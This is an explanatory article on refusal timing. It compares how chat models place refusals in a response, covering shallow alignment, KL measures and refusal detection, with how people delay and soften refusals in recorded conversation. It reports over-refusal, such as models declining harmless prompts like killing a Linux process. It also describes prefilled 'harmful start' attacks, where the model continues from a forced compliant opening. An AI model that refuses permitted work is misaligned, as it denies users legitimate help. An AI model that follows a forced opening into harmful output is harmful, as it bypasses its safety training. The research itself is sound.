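# Where in a response refusals occur and why timing matters for safety

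## How a language model writes a response and learns to refuse

A refusal is a response in which a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, declines a request, usually because the request looks harmful. The model may refuse in its first words, halfway through an answer, or not at all. The timing can matter to the reader, because a refusal that follows three paragraphs of harmful instructions comes too late. It can also affect the rest of the response, because the words already written change which words are likely to follow. Chat models mostly refuse at once, whereas people usually delay and soften a refusal. Much of the models' safety training seems to change only the first few words of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

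### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

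Write $x$ for the request and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response. The probability of the whole response is then a product of conditional probabilities, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train chat models, sets out:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose, for example, that after a harmful request a model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 as the first token, "cannot" 0.9 after "I", and "help" 0.8 after "I cannot". The response then opens with "I cannot help" with probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68. Now suppose the sampler instead picks "Sure", which had a probability of 0.01, as the first token. The figures for "cannot" and "help" no longer apply, because they assumed the response began with "I". The probability of each later token now depends on "Sure" being there, and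 text that starts with "Sure" usually goes on to answer.

Because the sampler draws at random, the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took prompts outside the clearly harmful category that six current models had each refused once, and gave them to each model four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the prompts got both refusals and non-refusals. Those shares changed a lot depending on how disputed cases were treated, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

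The generation loop never removes a token. A model can write "I should not continue with this", which will make further harmful text less likely, but the earlier text stays on the reader's screen and remains in the input the model uses to predict every later token. Removing that text requires an additional mechanism, such as software that deletes part of the response when the model produces a special signal.

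A conversation reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. The model continues from the marker that opens its own turn. Anyone who controls the input can place words after that marker, and the model will continue as if it had written them, because the formula does not include who wrote each token. Researchers use this to create a harmful start, a test or training condition in which the response already has a harmful opening. The depth of a point in a response is the number of response tokens before it. With a harmful start of depth $k$, the model samples the rest of its response from $P(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_k)$, and the tester checks for recovery, a return to safe text.

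### From base model to aligned model

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers use roughly three stages to turn the base model into an aligned model, which follows instructions but refuses harmful ones.

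In supervised fine-tuning the model trains on requests paired with model answers. The training loss for one pair is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the example response. The request itself adds nothing to the loss. Note that each term conditions on the example's own earlier tokens, so a refusal example trains the model's second word given a refusing first word, its third given a refusing first and second, and so on.

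Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better (the "chosen" response, $y_c$) and one worse (the "rejected" one, $y_r$). A common method, direct preference optimization or DPO, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the pairs move the model from the copy. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Each $P$ is the probability of a complete response, so the loss depends only on these totals, regardless of how much each token contributed.

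In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from a fixed rule, such as one that checks whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

In the supervised stage, a safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits such refusals into a statement that declines the request and a rationale for declining. For preference tuning, the natural pair is a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. The recipe in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gets both from the model itself. It samples three answers to each harmful prompt, plus one refusal forced by a system instruction, then pairs a refusal labeled as chosen with an unsafe answer labeled as rejected.

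Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published all the data and every intermediate version, shows the stages in practice. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took one base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning twice, producing two branches. The Instruct branch answers directly, while the Think branch first writes a reasoning trace, text in which the model works through the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the first two stages, reports that they involve 2.1 million examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety sets, supplies 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5%).

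*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on a standard set of harmful requests after different training stages, with another model judging the final answers. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. In the Instruct branch, the rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose at DPO, and was 3.9% in the finished model. In the Think branch, it was 8.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 7.6% in the finished model, also with a rise at DPO. Nearly all of the improvement in this family therefore came during supervised fine-tuning. The base model's figure needs some care because the judge counted only substantive help as unsafe, so a rambling answer passed even though it wasn't a refusal.

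Several developers have since moved to a branching recipe with the same ingredients. According to Lambert, models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 start with a shared supervised stage, which branches into about ten specialist models that each get their own further training. A last stage then trains a single model to reproduce what the specialists do.

When a model writes a reasoning trace before its final answer, a refusal in the answer's first words can be thousands of tokens deep in the response. The traces and answers that Ettinger and colleagues sampled from their Think models during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The trace can also contain harmful help even when the answer refuses, so Latif and colleagues judged the two separately.

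### Measuring how far training moved the model

To find where in a response training has changed a model, researchers give the base model and the aligned model the same text and compare their probabilities for the next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same vocabulary,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{w} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

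Take a vocabulary of two words, "Sure" and "Sorry". After a harmful request the base model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the aligned model 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the aligned model from the base model is

$$0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.8} + 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.2} = -0.208 + 1.354 = 1.146$$

Suppose both models are given a harmful start and compared again some way into the answer. The base model still has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the aligned model has 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence is 0.007, less than a hundredth of its value at the opening. Training greatly changed the opening choice but barely changed this later one. Plotting the divergence against depth shows how far into a response training affects the model's choices.

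KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not a true distance. With the base model first, the opening choice scores 1.363. Identical distributions score zero in either order. KL divergence reflects any change in the probabilities, including changes that alter tone, so a high value at some depth does not by itself mean the model is safer there.

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the same divergence from the score to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the divergence over a whole response is the sum of each token's contribution. Researchers therefore write of training "spending" a divergence budget at one depth or another, meaning at earlier or later tokens.

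### Counting refusals and harmful answers

Two rates recur in studies of refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that yield a harmful response under a given adversarial condition, such as a harmful start. Qi and colleagues, for example, tested 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 as the judge. They call the same share with no attack the harmfulness rate.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, typically one that shares surface features with harmful ones. In 2023, Llama 2's chat model became known for refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts that get a direct or indirect refusal. Neither this rate nor the attack success rate means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success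 rate of zero. The measured over-refusal rate also depends heavily on the test. Jordan found that current models refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in the older XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in the newer and harder FalseReject.

Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than from the model. Of 7,664 prompts that Jordan sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, a classifier stopped 794, and the model wrote refusals to another 790. Only the refusals that the model writes have a position in a response, though a user may not be able to tell the two kinds apart.

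The simplest way to detect a written refusal is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This worked tolerably when models refused in much the same words each time. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), for example, collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, and 72% were identical. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons. On 50 hand-labelled responses in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a phrase list caught 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84%. Phrase lists can also overcount refusals. The one in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) flagged half of the responses in a human-checked sample as refusals, more than the human raters did.

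Phrase matching has a worse problem for studying timing, because many versions check only the start of a response and so assume that refusals come first. Jordan shows that this causes errors in both directions on recent models. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, so matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from two judge models. Opus 5 opens its refusals conversationally, and matching gave 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges. A matcher that checks only the opening would also miss a refusal that begins mid-response. Searching the full text would find it, but would count the whole response as a refusal regardless of what came before the phrase.

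A judge model, a language model or classifier that reads the response and labels it, handles differences in wording better but is less reliable on replies that fall between refusal and compliance. The classifier in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) counted replies that steered the user towards support services as engagement, although they gave no harmful help. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge a written rule that an on-topic reply without the usable specifics is a refusal. On the five-step scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), such a reply would probably get a two, "soft/partial refusal". Judges that rate harm can both overestimate and miss it. One in *SARSteer* (2025) wrongly flagged 43 of 500 responses, mostly because the topic sounded dangerous, and missed 3 harmful ones. Another, in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025),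 overlooked subtle harm in 26 of 270 responses.

Human rating is the usual standard for checking the other two, but raters sometimes disagree. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters disagreed on some responses, and the consensus label used to check the automatic detectors leaves those responses out. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared a panel of automatic judges with three human raters on 50 responses. The panel differed from the human majority on five, and the human raters had split two to one on all five. Partial answers seem to be hard for both people and automatic judges to label, which is a problem here because a response that starts to help and then stops is a partial answer.

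An attack's measured success rate depends on what counts as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, which two older Llama models had written under an attack that adds an optimised string to the request. A human rater counted 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of the other's as successes. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two evaluators gave opposite results on which model was weaker. The cutoff also mattered. On a five-point scale, counting scores of three and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only fives gave 1.3%. Yet on all eight evaluators, a second attack, which edits the models' internal workings, had a success rate at least 58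 percentage points higher. Changing the evaluator may well erase a gap of two or three points between two training methods, but it will not erase a gap that large.

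## How people delay, soften and time their refusals

When people refuse each other, their replies can also be neither a clear yes nor a clear no, but researchers have studied these refusals for much longer and have timed them to the millisecond. Most of this work belongs to conversation analysis, which uses recordings of real talk to study how people organise it. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed the field in the 1960s, as Goodwin and Heritage recount in *Conversation Analysis* (1990). Conversation analysts rejected Noam Chomsky's view, which many linguists had accepted, that everyday speech was too faulty to be worth studying and that linguists should work with idealised sentences. They transcribe pauses, breaths, false starts and overlaps along with the words, because any of these can affect what the other person does next.

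Much of conversation consists of paired actions by different people. A greeting calls for a greeting, a question for an answer, and an invitation for an acceptance or a refusal. Conversation analysts call these adjacency pairs. Goodwin and Heritage stress that the pairing is a norm and not just a statistical regularity. When someone doesn't return a greeting, the greeter notices and may draw unflattering conclusions.

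Accepting an invitation goes along with what the inviter has started, while refusing blocks it and can embarrass both people. Conversation analysts therefore call acceptance the preferred response and refusal the dispreferred response. Pillet-Shore (2017), in *Preference Organization*, explains that these terms describe public conduct, not private wishes. Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, give the example of someone who feels obliged to offer others their last chocolates but hopes nobody takes one. Taking a chocolate is still the preferred response. The preferred response can change with the circumstances, though. If a host who has had no pie offers a guest the last piece, the polite reply may well be no.

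### Two invitations and two replies

The standard example comes from a telephone call in which Rose invites Bea over twice. One invitation is open-ended. Rose asks why Bea doesn't come and see her sometimes, and Bea starts saying "I would like to" before Rose has finished. Bea turns down the other invitation, which is to come over for a cup of coffee that same morning.

Bea does several things before she refuses Rose's offer. She takes an audible breath, which signals that she is about to reply. Then she says "well", which commonly warns that a reply will not be straightforward. She shows appreciation by calling the offer "awfully sweet", and only then says "I don't think I can make it this morning". The hedge "I don't think" makes the refusal sound uncertain, although it isn't open to negotiation. After some more hesitation, she explains that she is running an advertisement in the paper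 and has to stay near the phone. This reason is about whether she can come, not whether she wants to, so it doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with Rose's company or coffee.

John Heritage argued in 1984 that these features are typical of how people refuse invitations, and that the delay is useful. Pillet-Shore explains that it gives the inviter a chance to improve or withdraw the invitation, so the other person may never have to say no. In an example that Anita Pomerantz published the same year, and that Bögels and colleagues retell, one speaker asks whether a place has a good cook. After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same speaker rephrases the question as "Nothing special?", so the other person's "No" expresses agreement.

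Judy Davidson collected cases in which people revise an invitation or offer before anyone has refused it. In one, a speaker tells two people that they can both stay, hears nothing for 0.4 seconds, and adds that there is plenty of room. The addition deals with a likely reason for refusing. Schegloff wrote in 2007 that the gap before a dispreferred response, such as a refusal, is "commonly overlong". Kendrick and Torreira tested that claim in *The Timing and Construction of Preference* (2015) by timing a large set of replies, and their results cast doubt on it.

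### Refusals without the word "no"

Many assertiveness and date-rape prevention courses teach young women to refuse unwanted sex with a clear, immediate "no" and no explanation. In *Just Say No?*, Kitzinger and Frith (1999) object that people hardly ever refuse anything that way, and argue that nobody should need to say "no" for others to understand a refusal.

Kitzinger and Frith's main evidence is a set of recorded exchanges in which a listener treats a reply as a refusal even though it doesn't contain the word "no". In one of Davidson's cases, a speaker offers to show someone a few things on a computer, gets no immediate answer, and offers to teach some programming as well. After 0.6 seconds the other person says "Well I don't know" about getting so involved. The first speaker answers that it's really interesting, which makes sense only as an attempt to change the other person's mind.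 Kitzinger and Frith also cite a study of more than 100 requests by four-year-olds in Aberdeen, whose parents often turned them down without saying "no".

Even a "yes" can seem like a refusal. In one phone call, a caller asks another to phone someone that night. The other answers "yeah", and after a very short pause the first caller says "please". Kitzinger and Frith read the "please" as a response to a delayed and weak acceptance. But their transcript marks no gap before the "yeah", so delay can't explain the "please". The "yeah" may have sounded half-hearted, or the first caller may just have been polite.

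Kitzinger and Frith draw on focus groups with 58 female school and university students. Many of the women said that a bare refusal would make them feel rude, arrogant or foolish. They recommended excuses such as illness, which suggest that the speaker can't have sex rather than doesn't want to, and softer wordings such as "not ready yet". In their own terms, they described much the same conventions that conversation analysts had found in recordings. Kitzinger and Frith conclude from this that a man who says he missed an indirect refusal is claiming not to know conventions that he uses every day.

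The recordings support that argument well for ordinary invitations and requests. The evidence is less direct for sexual refusals, because Kitzinger and Frith knew of no study that had recorded any as they happened, and the women in the groups only described refusals. The groups also included no men, but O'Byrne and colleagues (2006) later held two focus groups with young men and reported that they shared the same understanding. Recordings also can't show what a speaker privately meant, only how the other person responded, which is all that conversation analysts claim to know.

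### Corrections in the middle of a reply

People sometimes change direction partway through a reply. In self-repair, a speaker corrects their own talk, usually by breaking off and starting again. Someone who says "the fro-, toad" cuts off one word and replaces it with another. The listener has still heard "fro-" but understands that the speaker means "toad". As in a model's response, the correction changes only how the listener interprets the abandoned words and doesn't erase them.

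Repair can apply to a single sound or to a misunderstanding that takes several people several turns to sort out. Goodwin and Heritage describe it as the "self-righting" mechanism that language and understanding need. When a speaker makes a mistake, others tend to hold back and let the speaker fix it before correcting it themselves. Pillet-Shore lists correcting others, criticizing them and giving unsolicited advice among the actions that speakers typically delay or soften.

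Self-repair can also turn a plain yes into a qualified one. In one of the calls that Kendrick and Torreira studied, Ed suggests Thursday evening and Leslie agrees at once, saying "yes" more than once. Then Leslie seems to remember something, says "Oh, Thursday", begins "I'm f—", perhaps on the way to "free", and breaks off. Leslie then says that she is going out at about half past seven but will be in before that. The reply is still an acceptance, but a much narrower one than its opening words suggested, and anyone who judged it by those words would miss the condition.

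### When 195 replies began

The classic account rests mostly on single cases and small collections, which can show that refusals are sometimes late but not how often. Larger studies of timing reported averages. In 2009 Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed the answers to 219 yes/no questions. On average, "yes" answers began about 75 milliseconds (ms) after the question ended, and "no" answers about 400 ms after. As Kendrick and Torreira point out, a few very late answers can produce such a difference even if most "no" answers are as quick as most "yes" answers. For example, nine replies at 250 ms and one at 1,750 ms average 400 ms.

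Kendrick and Torreira went through 185 telephone calls in English and picked out every invitation, offer, request, suggestion and proposal. They kept the 195 whose replies they could time cleanly. They counted a reply as an acceptance if any part of it accepted and as a refusal otherwise, which gave 123 acceptances and 72 refusals. A second person coded a fifth of the replies and agreed with them on 87% of those. Some of the refusals only withhold a yes. For example, Nancy answers an invitation to visit only by calling Emma a real sweetheart.

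The delay before a reply depends on what counts as its start. The first sound of Bea's refusal came 151 ms after Rose stopped speaking, but "that's awfully sweet" began at 767 ms, after a breath and "well". Kendrick and Torreira therefore measured three delays for each reply: the time to its first sound, which may be a breath or a click; to its first word, including "well" and "um"; and to the reply proper, which starts after any such opening words.

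| Timed to | Most frequent delay | Late replies |
|---|---|---|
| First sound | Refusals about 50 ms earlier than acceptances | After 750 ms: 15.3% of refusals, 4.1% of acceptances |
| First word | About 250 ms for both | After 700 ms: 25.0% of refusals, 8.9% of acceptances |
| Reply proper | About 300 ms for acceptances, 600 ms for refusals | After 600 ms: 47.2% of refusals, 19.5% of acceptances |

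Refusals tend to start slightly sooner than acceptances when timed to the first sound, the opposite of what Schegloff's description would suggest. This seems to be because nearly half of the refusals began with an in-breath, and people often breathe in while the other person is still talking. The most common delay is the same for both when timed to the first word. Typical delays differ clearly only when timed to the acceptance or refusal itself. People who refuse therefore usually start at about the normal time and put other things before the refusal, rather than leaving a longer silence.

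Converting the first-word percentages back into counts gives 18 refusals and 11 acceptances that began after 700 ms. Refusals therefore made up 62% of these late replies, compared with 37% of all replies. A long silence is a fairly good sign that a refusal is coming, but three-quarters of the refusals (54 of 72) began sooner. Kendrick and Torreira write at one point that very late replies are refusals "with very few exceptions", which is too strong, because more than a third of the late replies in their own figures were acceptances.

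Even quick refusals require some planning. Kendrick and Torreira cite psycholinguistic work showing that a speaker needs at least 600 ms to prepare a simple utterance. Someone who accepts or refuses after 250 ms must therefore have begun preparing while the other person was still talking.

Two of Kendrick and Torreira's choices may make refusals look more punctual than they are. They left out 33 exchanges in which the inviter added something after a silence, or the other person asked a question before replying, because such exchanges have no single gap to measure. But the classic account predicts that an inviter will break a silence to revise the invitation when a refusal is coming, so leaving these exchanges out probably removed some of the longest delays before refusals. Kendrick and Torreira also treated acceptance as the preferred reply to every offer. In one call, Leslie offers Joy some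 frozen fruit as a small repayment for a favour, and Joy refuses so fast that she overlaps the end of the offer. Accepting would have suggested that Joy had helped for a reward, so refusal may have been the preferred response, in which case its speed fits the classic account.

In Kendrick and Torreira's calls, the normal gap before any reply was about two-tenths of a second, and 63% of the replies that began within 300 ms were acceptances with no qualification. These figures count against the common claim, made by Kitzinger and Frith following a 1983 textbook by Stephen Levinson, that a pause of two-tenths of a second can be enough to imply a refusal.

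Part of the disagreement may come from how analysts time silences. Traditionally they count in their heads, with a phrase such as "one Mississippi", at a pace that matches the talk. Jefferson had timed 150 of the same replies this way, and Kendrick and Torreira found that her figures were closely related to theirs but lower:

$$\text{Jefferson's timing} \approx 0.839 \times \text{measured gap} - 121 \text{ ms}$$

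A measured gap of 500 ms would therefore appear in one of Jefferson's transcripts as about 0.3 seconds. Schegloff illustrated overlong gaps with two examples of 0.3 seconds, at least one of them from a collection that Jefferson transcribed. The silence in that example may have lasted about 500 ms, which is longer than usual but well short of 700 ms.

### How strongly "well" predicts a refusal

The opening words separate refusals from acceptances better than silence does. About 21 of the 72 refusals began with "well", and 6 of the 123 acceptances. Given a reply that begins with "well", the probability that it is a refusal is

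$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{well}) = \frac{21}{21 + 6} = 0.78$$

We can get the same answer using odds. Before the reply starts, the odds of a refusal are 72 to 123, or 0.59. "Well" is about six times as common in refusals (29.2%) as in acceptances (4.9%), so hearing it multiplies the odds by six, to 3.5, which is again a probability of 0.78.

The probability that a reply with "well" is a refusal depends on how common refusals are overall. If people refused only one invitation in ten, and used "well" as they do in these calls, the word would raise the odds of a refusal from 0.11 to 0.66, a probability of only 0.40. Refusals may be unusually common in this sample. Kendrick and Torreira suggest that people turn down requests for a commitment more readily than they withhold an answer to a question.

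A reply that starts with "um" or "uh" has a 0.67 probability of being a refusal, and one that starts with an in-breath has a 0.60 probability. When a reply has none of these openings, the probability falls to 0.21, compared with a base rate of 0.37. About a third of the refusals (25 of 72) have none of these openings, and looking only for "well" would miss 51.

### The action and the format of a reply

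People can accept in a hesitant, roundabout way, and they can refuse bluntly. Schegloff observed in 1988 that what a reply does is separate from how the speaker builds it. Kendrick and Torreira later called these the action and the turn format. The preferred format is plain and prompt, while the dispreferred format has hedges, conditions and delays, as in Bea's refusal.

When Skip asks whether Sunday would be all right, Joyce takes 563 ms to give a qualified acceptance, "Yes as far as I know", and then goes to check with her husband. In another call, Emma proposes to come down after lunch. Margy says nothing for a full second, then "Well", then a low, flat "Okay". Emma doesn't take this as settled and asks whether the work has to be done now. By contrast, when Mark asks Nan whether she wants to go to a carnival, she flatly refuses after 106 ms with "Oh no". She explains that she is tired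 only after a further pause, once the refusal is complete.

An acceptance counted as qualified if it depended on something else (such as another person's agreement), contained a hedge such as "I think", sounded reluctant, or led the other person to treat it as not good enough. A refusal counted as flat if it contained "no" or an equally explicit rejection, with nothing to soften it. The counts of late replies in the last column were calculated from Kendrick and Torreira's percentages.

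| Reply | Number | Most frequent delay to first word | Began after 700 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | 87 | 275 ms | 2 |
| Qualified acceptance | 36 | 500 ms | 9 |
| Ordinary refusal | 54 | 325 ms | 17 |
| Flat refusal | 18 | 50 ms before the other person finished | 1 |

A reply's format predicts its timing much better than whether it accepts or refuses. The most common start times for plain acceptances and ordinary refusals are within 50 ms of each other, whereas qualified acceptances typically come later than either. Flat refusals are the fastest replies, and a third of them overlap the end of the invitation. Of the 29 replies that began after 700 ms, 26 had the dispreferred format but only 18 were refusals. A long silence is therefore a fairly reliable sign that the reply won't be a plain yes, but a much less reliable sign that it will be a refusal.

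The change in format also shows up earlier. Between 150 and 300 ms, 76% of replies had the preferred format. The share fell to 42% just after 300 ms and to 15% after 600 ms. After a gap of half a second, a simple "sure" is less likely, but the listener can still tell little about whether the answer will be yes or no.

Some of this link may come from the definitions. Kendrick and Torreira ignored timing when they classified the replies, but they counted an acceptance as qualified only if the other person treated it as inadequate, and people might do so because the reply was slow. "Ordinary refusal" is also a broad category that covers every refusal that isn't flat, including counter-proposals with no hedge or apology. The difference in timing is large enough that it would probably remain under stricter definitions, but its exact size is uncertain.

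### How listeners interpret a delay

If delays go with refusals and half-hearted acceptances, listeners could learn to hear them as signs of reluctance. Felicia Roberts and colleagues tested this with staged telephone calls in which one friend asks another for a favour and the other agrees. In the first experiment, as Kendrick and Torreira describe it, the gap before the "sure" lasted 0, 600 or 1,200 ms. Listeners rated the friend's willingness to help on a six-point scale, and they gave lower ratings after longer gaps. A later study found that speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese all judged delays this way.

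Roberts and Alexander Francis then varied the gap from 200 to 1,200 ms in steps of 100 ms. Ratings did not differ reliably between 200 and 700 ms, but dropped between 700 and 800 ms, close to the point at which refusals begin to outnumber acceptances in real calls. The match hints that listeners were expecting a refusal, but they had always heard the friend say yes before they gave a rating, so the experiments only show how delay affects the way people take an acceptance. Listeners still had reason to be suspicious of a late yes, because 9 of the 11 late acceptances in the real calls were qualified.

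Bögels and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 32 Dutch speakers to find out what answer people expect before they hear it. The participants heard 120 invitations, offers, requests and proposals from recorded telephone calls, each followed by a gap of 300 or 1,000 ms and then a "yes" or a "no" from elsewhere in the recordings. The researchers looked at the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 ms after a word begins and is larger when the word fits its context poorly.

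After the short gap, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes", which suggests that listeners had expected a yes. After the long gap, the difference disappeared. A second of silence seems to have removed the expectation of a yes without creating an equally strong expectation of a no. People may still expect agreement to some degree whatever the delay, or they may have met too few long gaps to learn what usually follows them.

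A later brain response was stronger for "no" after both gaps. Bögels and colleagues think this response reflects the extra work of dealing with a refusal's social consequences, especially since these refusals came without a "well" or a reason. They could not fully rule out that the response was stronger because "no" is less common, as "yes" occurs at least five times as often in the Dutch recordings. The participants were overhearing other people's calls and might have reacted more strongly to a refusal of their own invitation.

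People also delay for reasons other than refusal. Bögels and colleagues cite studies which found that people take longer to answer factual questions when they are unsure, and longer before a lie than before the truth. Those studies concern facts and personal events, not commitments, so they don't explain the results for invitations. Still, a silence is ambiguous unless the listener knows what kind of reply the question calls for.

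### Other languages and written messages

What counts as a long silence varies from one language to another. Stivers and colleagues also compared answers to yes/no questions in ten languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that the average gap was 208 ms overall, ranging from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish. Answers that confirmed what the question suggested came faster on average than answers that denied it, and the difference was statistically reliable in seven of the ten languages. The pattern therefore extends well beyond English, though these averages have the weakness that Kendrick and Torreira identified.

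The 700 ms threshold probably doesn't apply as widely. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 750 ms between questions and answers in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, based on 62 exchanges. A delay that would worry an English speaker is ordinary there. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reviews Dutch, Swedish and English recordings in which 70% to 82% of all changes of speaker took less than 500 ms. Listeners presumably judge a gap against what is normal for the language, and perhaps for the particular speaker.

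Refusals also tend to come late in text messages, on a much longer time scale than in speech. Rendle-Short (2015), in *Dispreferred responses when texting*, examined 329 exchanges in which someone made a request or an invitation by text. Replies that took more than a minute were much more likely to be "no" than "yes". This delay appears even though a person who is texting has no need to fill a silence or take a breath, and can write and delete a refusal several times before sending it. Whether it comes from reluctance, the time it takes to compose an excuse, or both can't be determined from the time between messages alone.

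### When a delay comes before a yes

Most of the evidence so far concerns the first reply to an invitation or request, but a delay can mean something different once a person has already resisted. Stokoe, Huma and colleagues (2019), in *When delayed responses are productive*, studied British and American recordings of people trying to persuade others: mediators and salespeople with possible clients, police negotiators with people in a suicidal crisis, and emergency call-takers with suicidal callers. In these conversations, people who had resisted earlier sometimes delayed their reply and then went along with the proposal.

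Stokoe and colleagues explain this by the need to save face. Someone who turns down a proposal and then agrees as soon as they are asked again appears to have given in. If they pause first, their agreement is separated from the proposal they rejected and can pass for a new decision. A negotiator who takes every silence as another refusal and hurries to fill it might cut off the reply they were hoping for.

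## Where chat models put their refusals, compared with people

People who turn down an invitation usually say something else first, whereas chat models usually refuse straight away. The models of a few years ago did so in nearly identical words. In 2024 Qi and colleagues gave two of these models 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". One of Llama's refusals was 325 tokens long, but its first two words already made the refusal clear.

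### How often a refusal comes later

Those requests were openly harmful, which makes an early refusal easy. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) counted refusal positions under six attacks, some of which disguise the request, for example as code. Across 800 adversarial queries, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the counts were 441 and 2. Once a response had passed five tokens without a refusal, the chance of a later one was about 0.6% for both models (2 of 322 and 2 of 359).

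Most of the responses without a refusal were probably harmful, though some may have been harmless. When people scored the larger model's responses, two of the attacks succeeded on 80.5% and 90% of the queries. The paper calls this pattern refusal position bias and proposes a training method to counter it.

Newer models show much the same pattern on ordinary requests. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* collected 8,512 refusals from seven open models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, which always chose the most probable next token. The model started as if it were complying and declined later in only 31 of them (0.36%). These declines began a median of 22 tokens into the response. In 29 of the 31, the model declined before giving any of the requested content, typically just after offering to help with something related. In the other two, it had already given part of that content.

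Two small Gemma models and Llama 3.1 produced all but one of the 31, so this kind of opening seems specific to particular models. Because the responses stopped at 128 tokens, the count leaves out any refusal that would have come later. The prompts contained no attacks, so the figures can't show whether newer models refuse late more often than LLaMA3 did under attack.

The openings vary more than the 2024 figures suggest. Of Qwen2.5's 1,107 refusals, at least 206 (19%) opened by objecting to or deflecting the request, with words such as "I understand you're looking for". Across all seven models, the share was at least 5%. Both figures are minimums because the researchers examined only the refusals that their list of known refusal phrases had missed.

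### Three measures of a model's delay

Kendrick and Torreira measured how long people took to make their first sound, say their first word and begin the reply itself. A model's response has three rough counterparts: the seconds until the first token appears, how far into the response the first refusal words appear, and how far in the refusal becomes unmistakable. None of these studies pairs the human and model measures, so the comparison is only an analogy.

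The seconds before the first token are the least informative of the three. Computing the first token takes the same work whether it turns out to be "I" or "Sure". The wait depends on things like the length of the request, server load, and whether the model writes a reasoning trace first. Unlike a long pause from a friend, one from a chat model usually doesn't suggest reluctance.

The other two measures can differ by a few tokens. On one set of harmful requests in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". The third token is "sorry", and the seventh is "cannot" or the first part of "can't" or "don't". At the third token the response could still become "I'm sorry to hear that", followed by help, but by the seventh it is clearly a refusal. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, this four-token gap lasts 80 milliseconds, too short for a reader to notice.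 With Llama 2's "I cannot", the gap nearly disappears.

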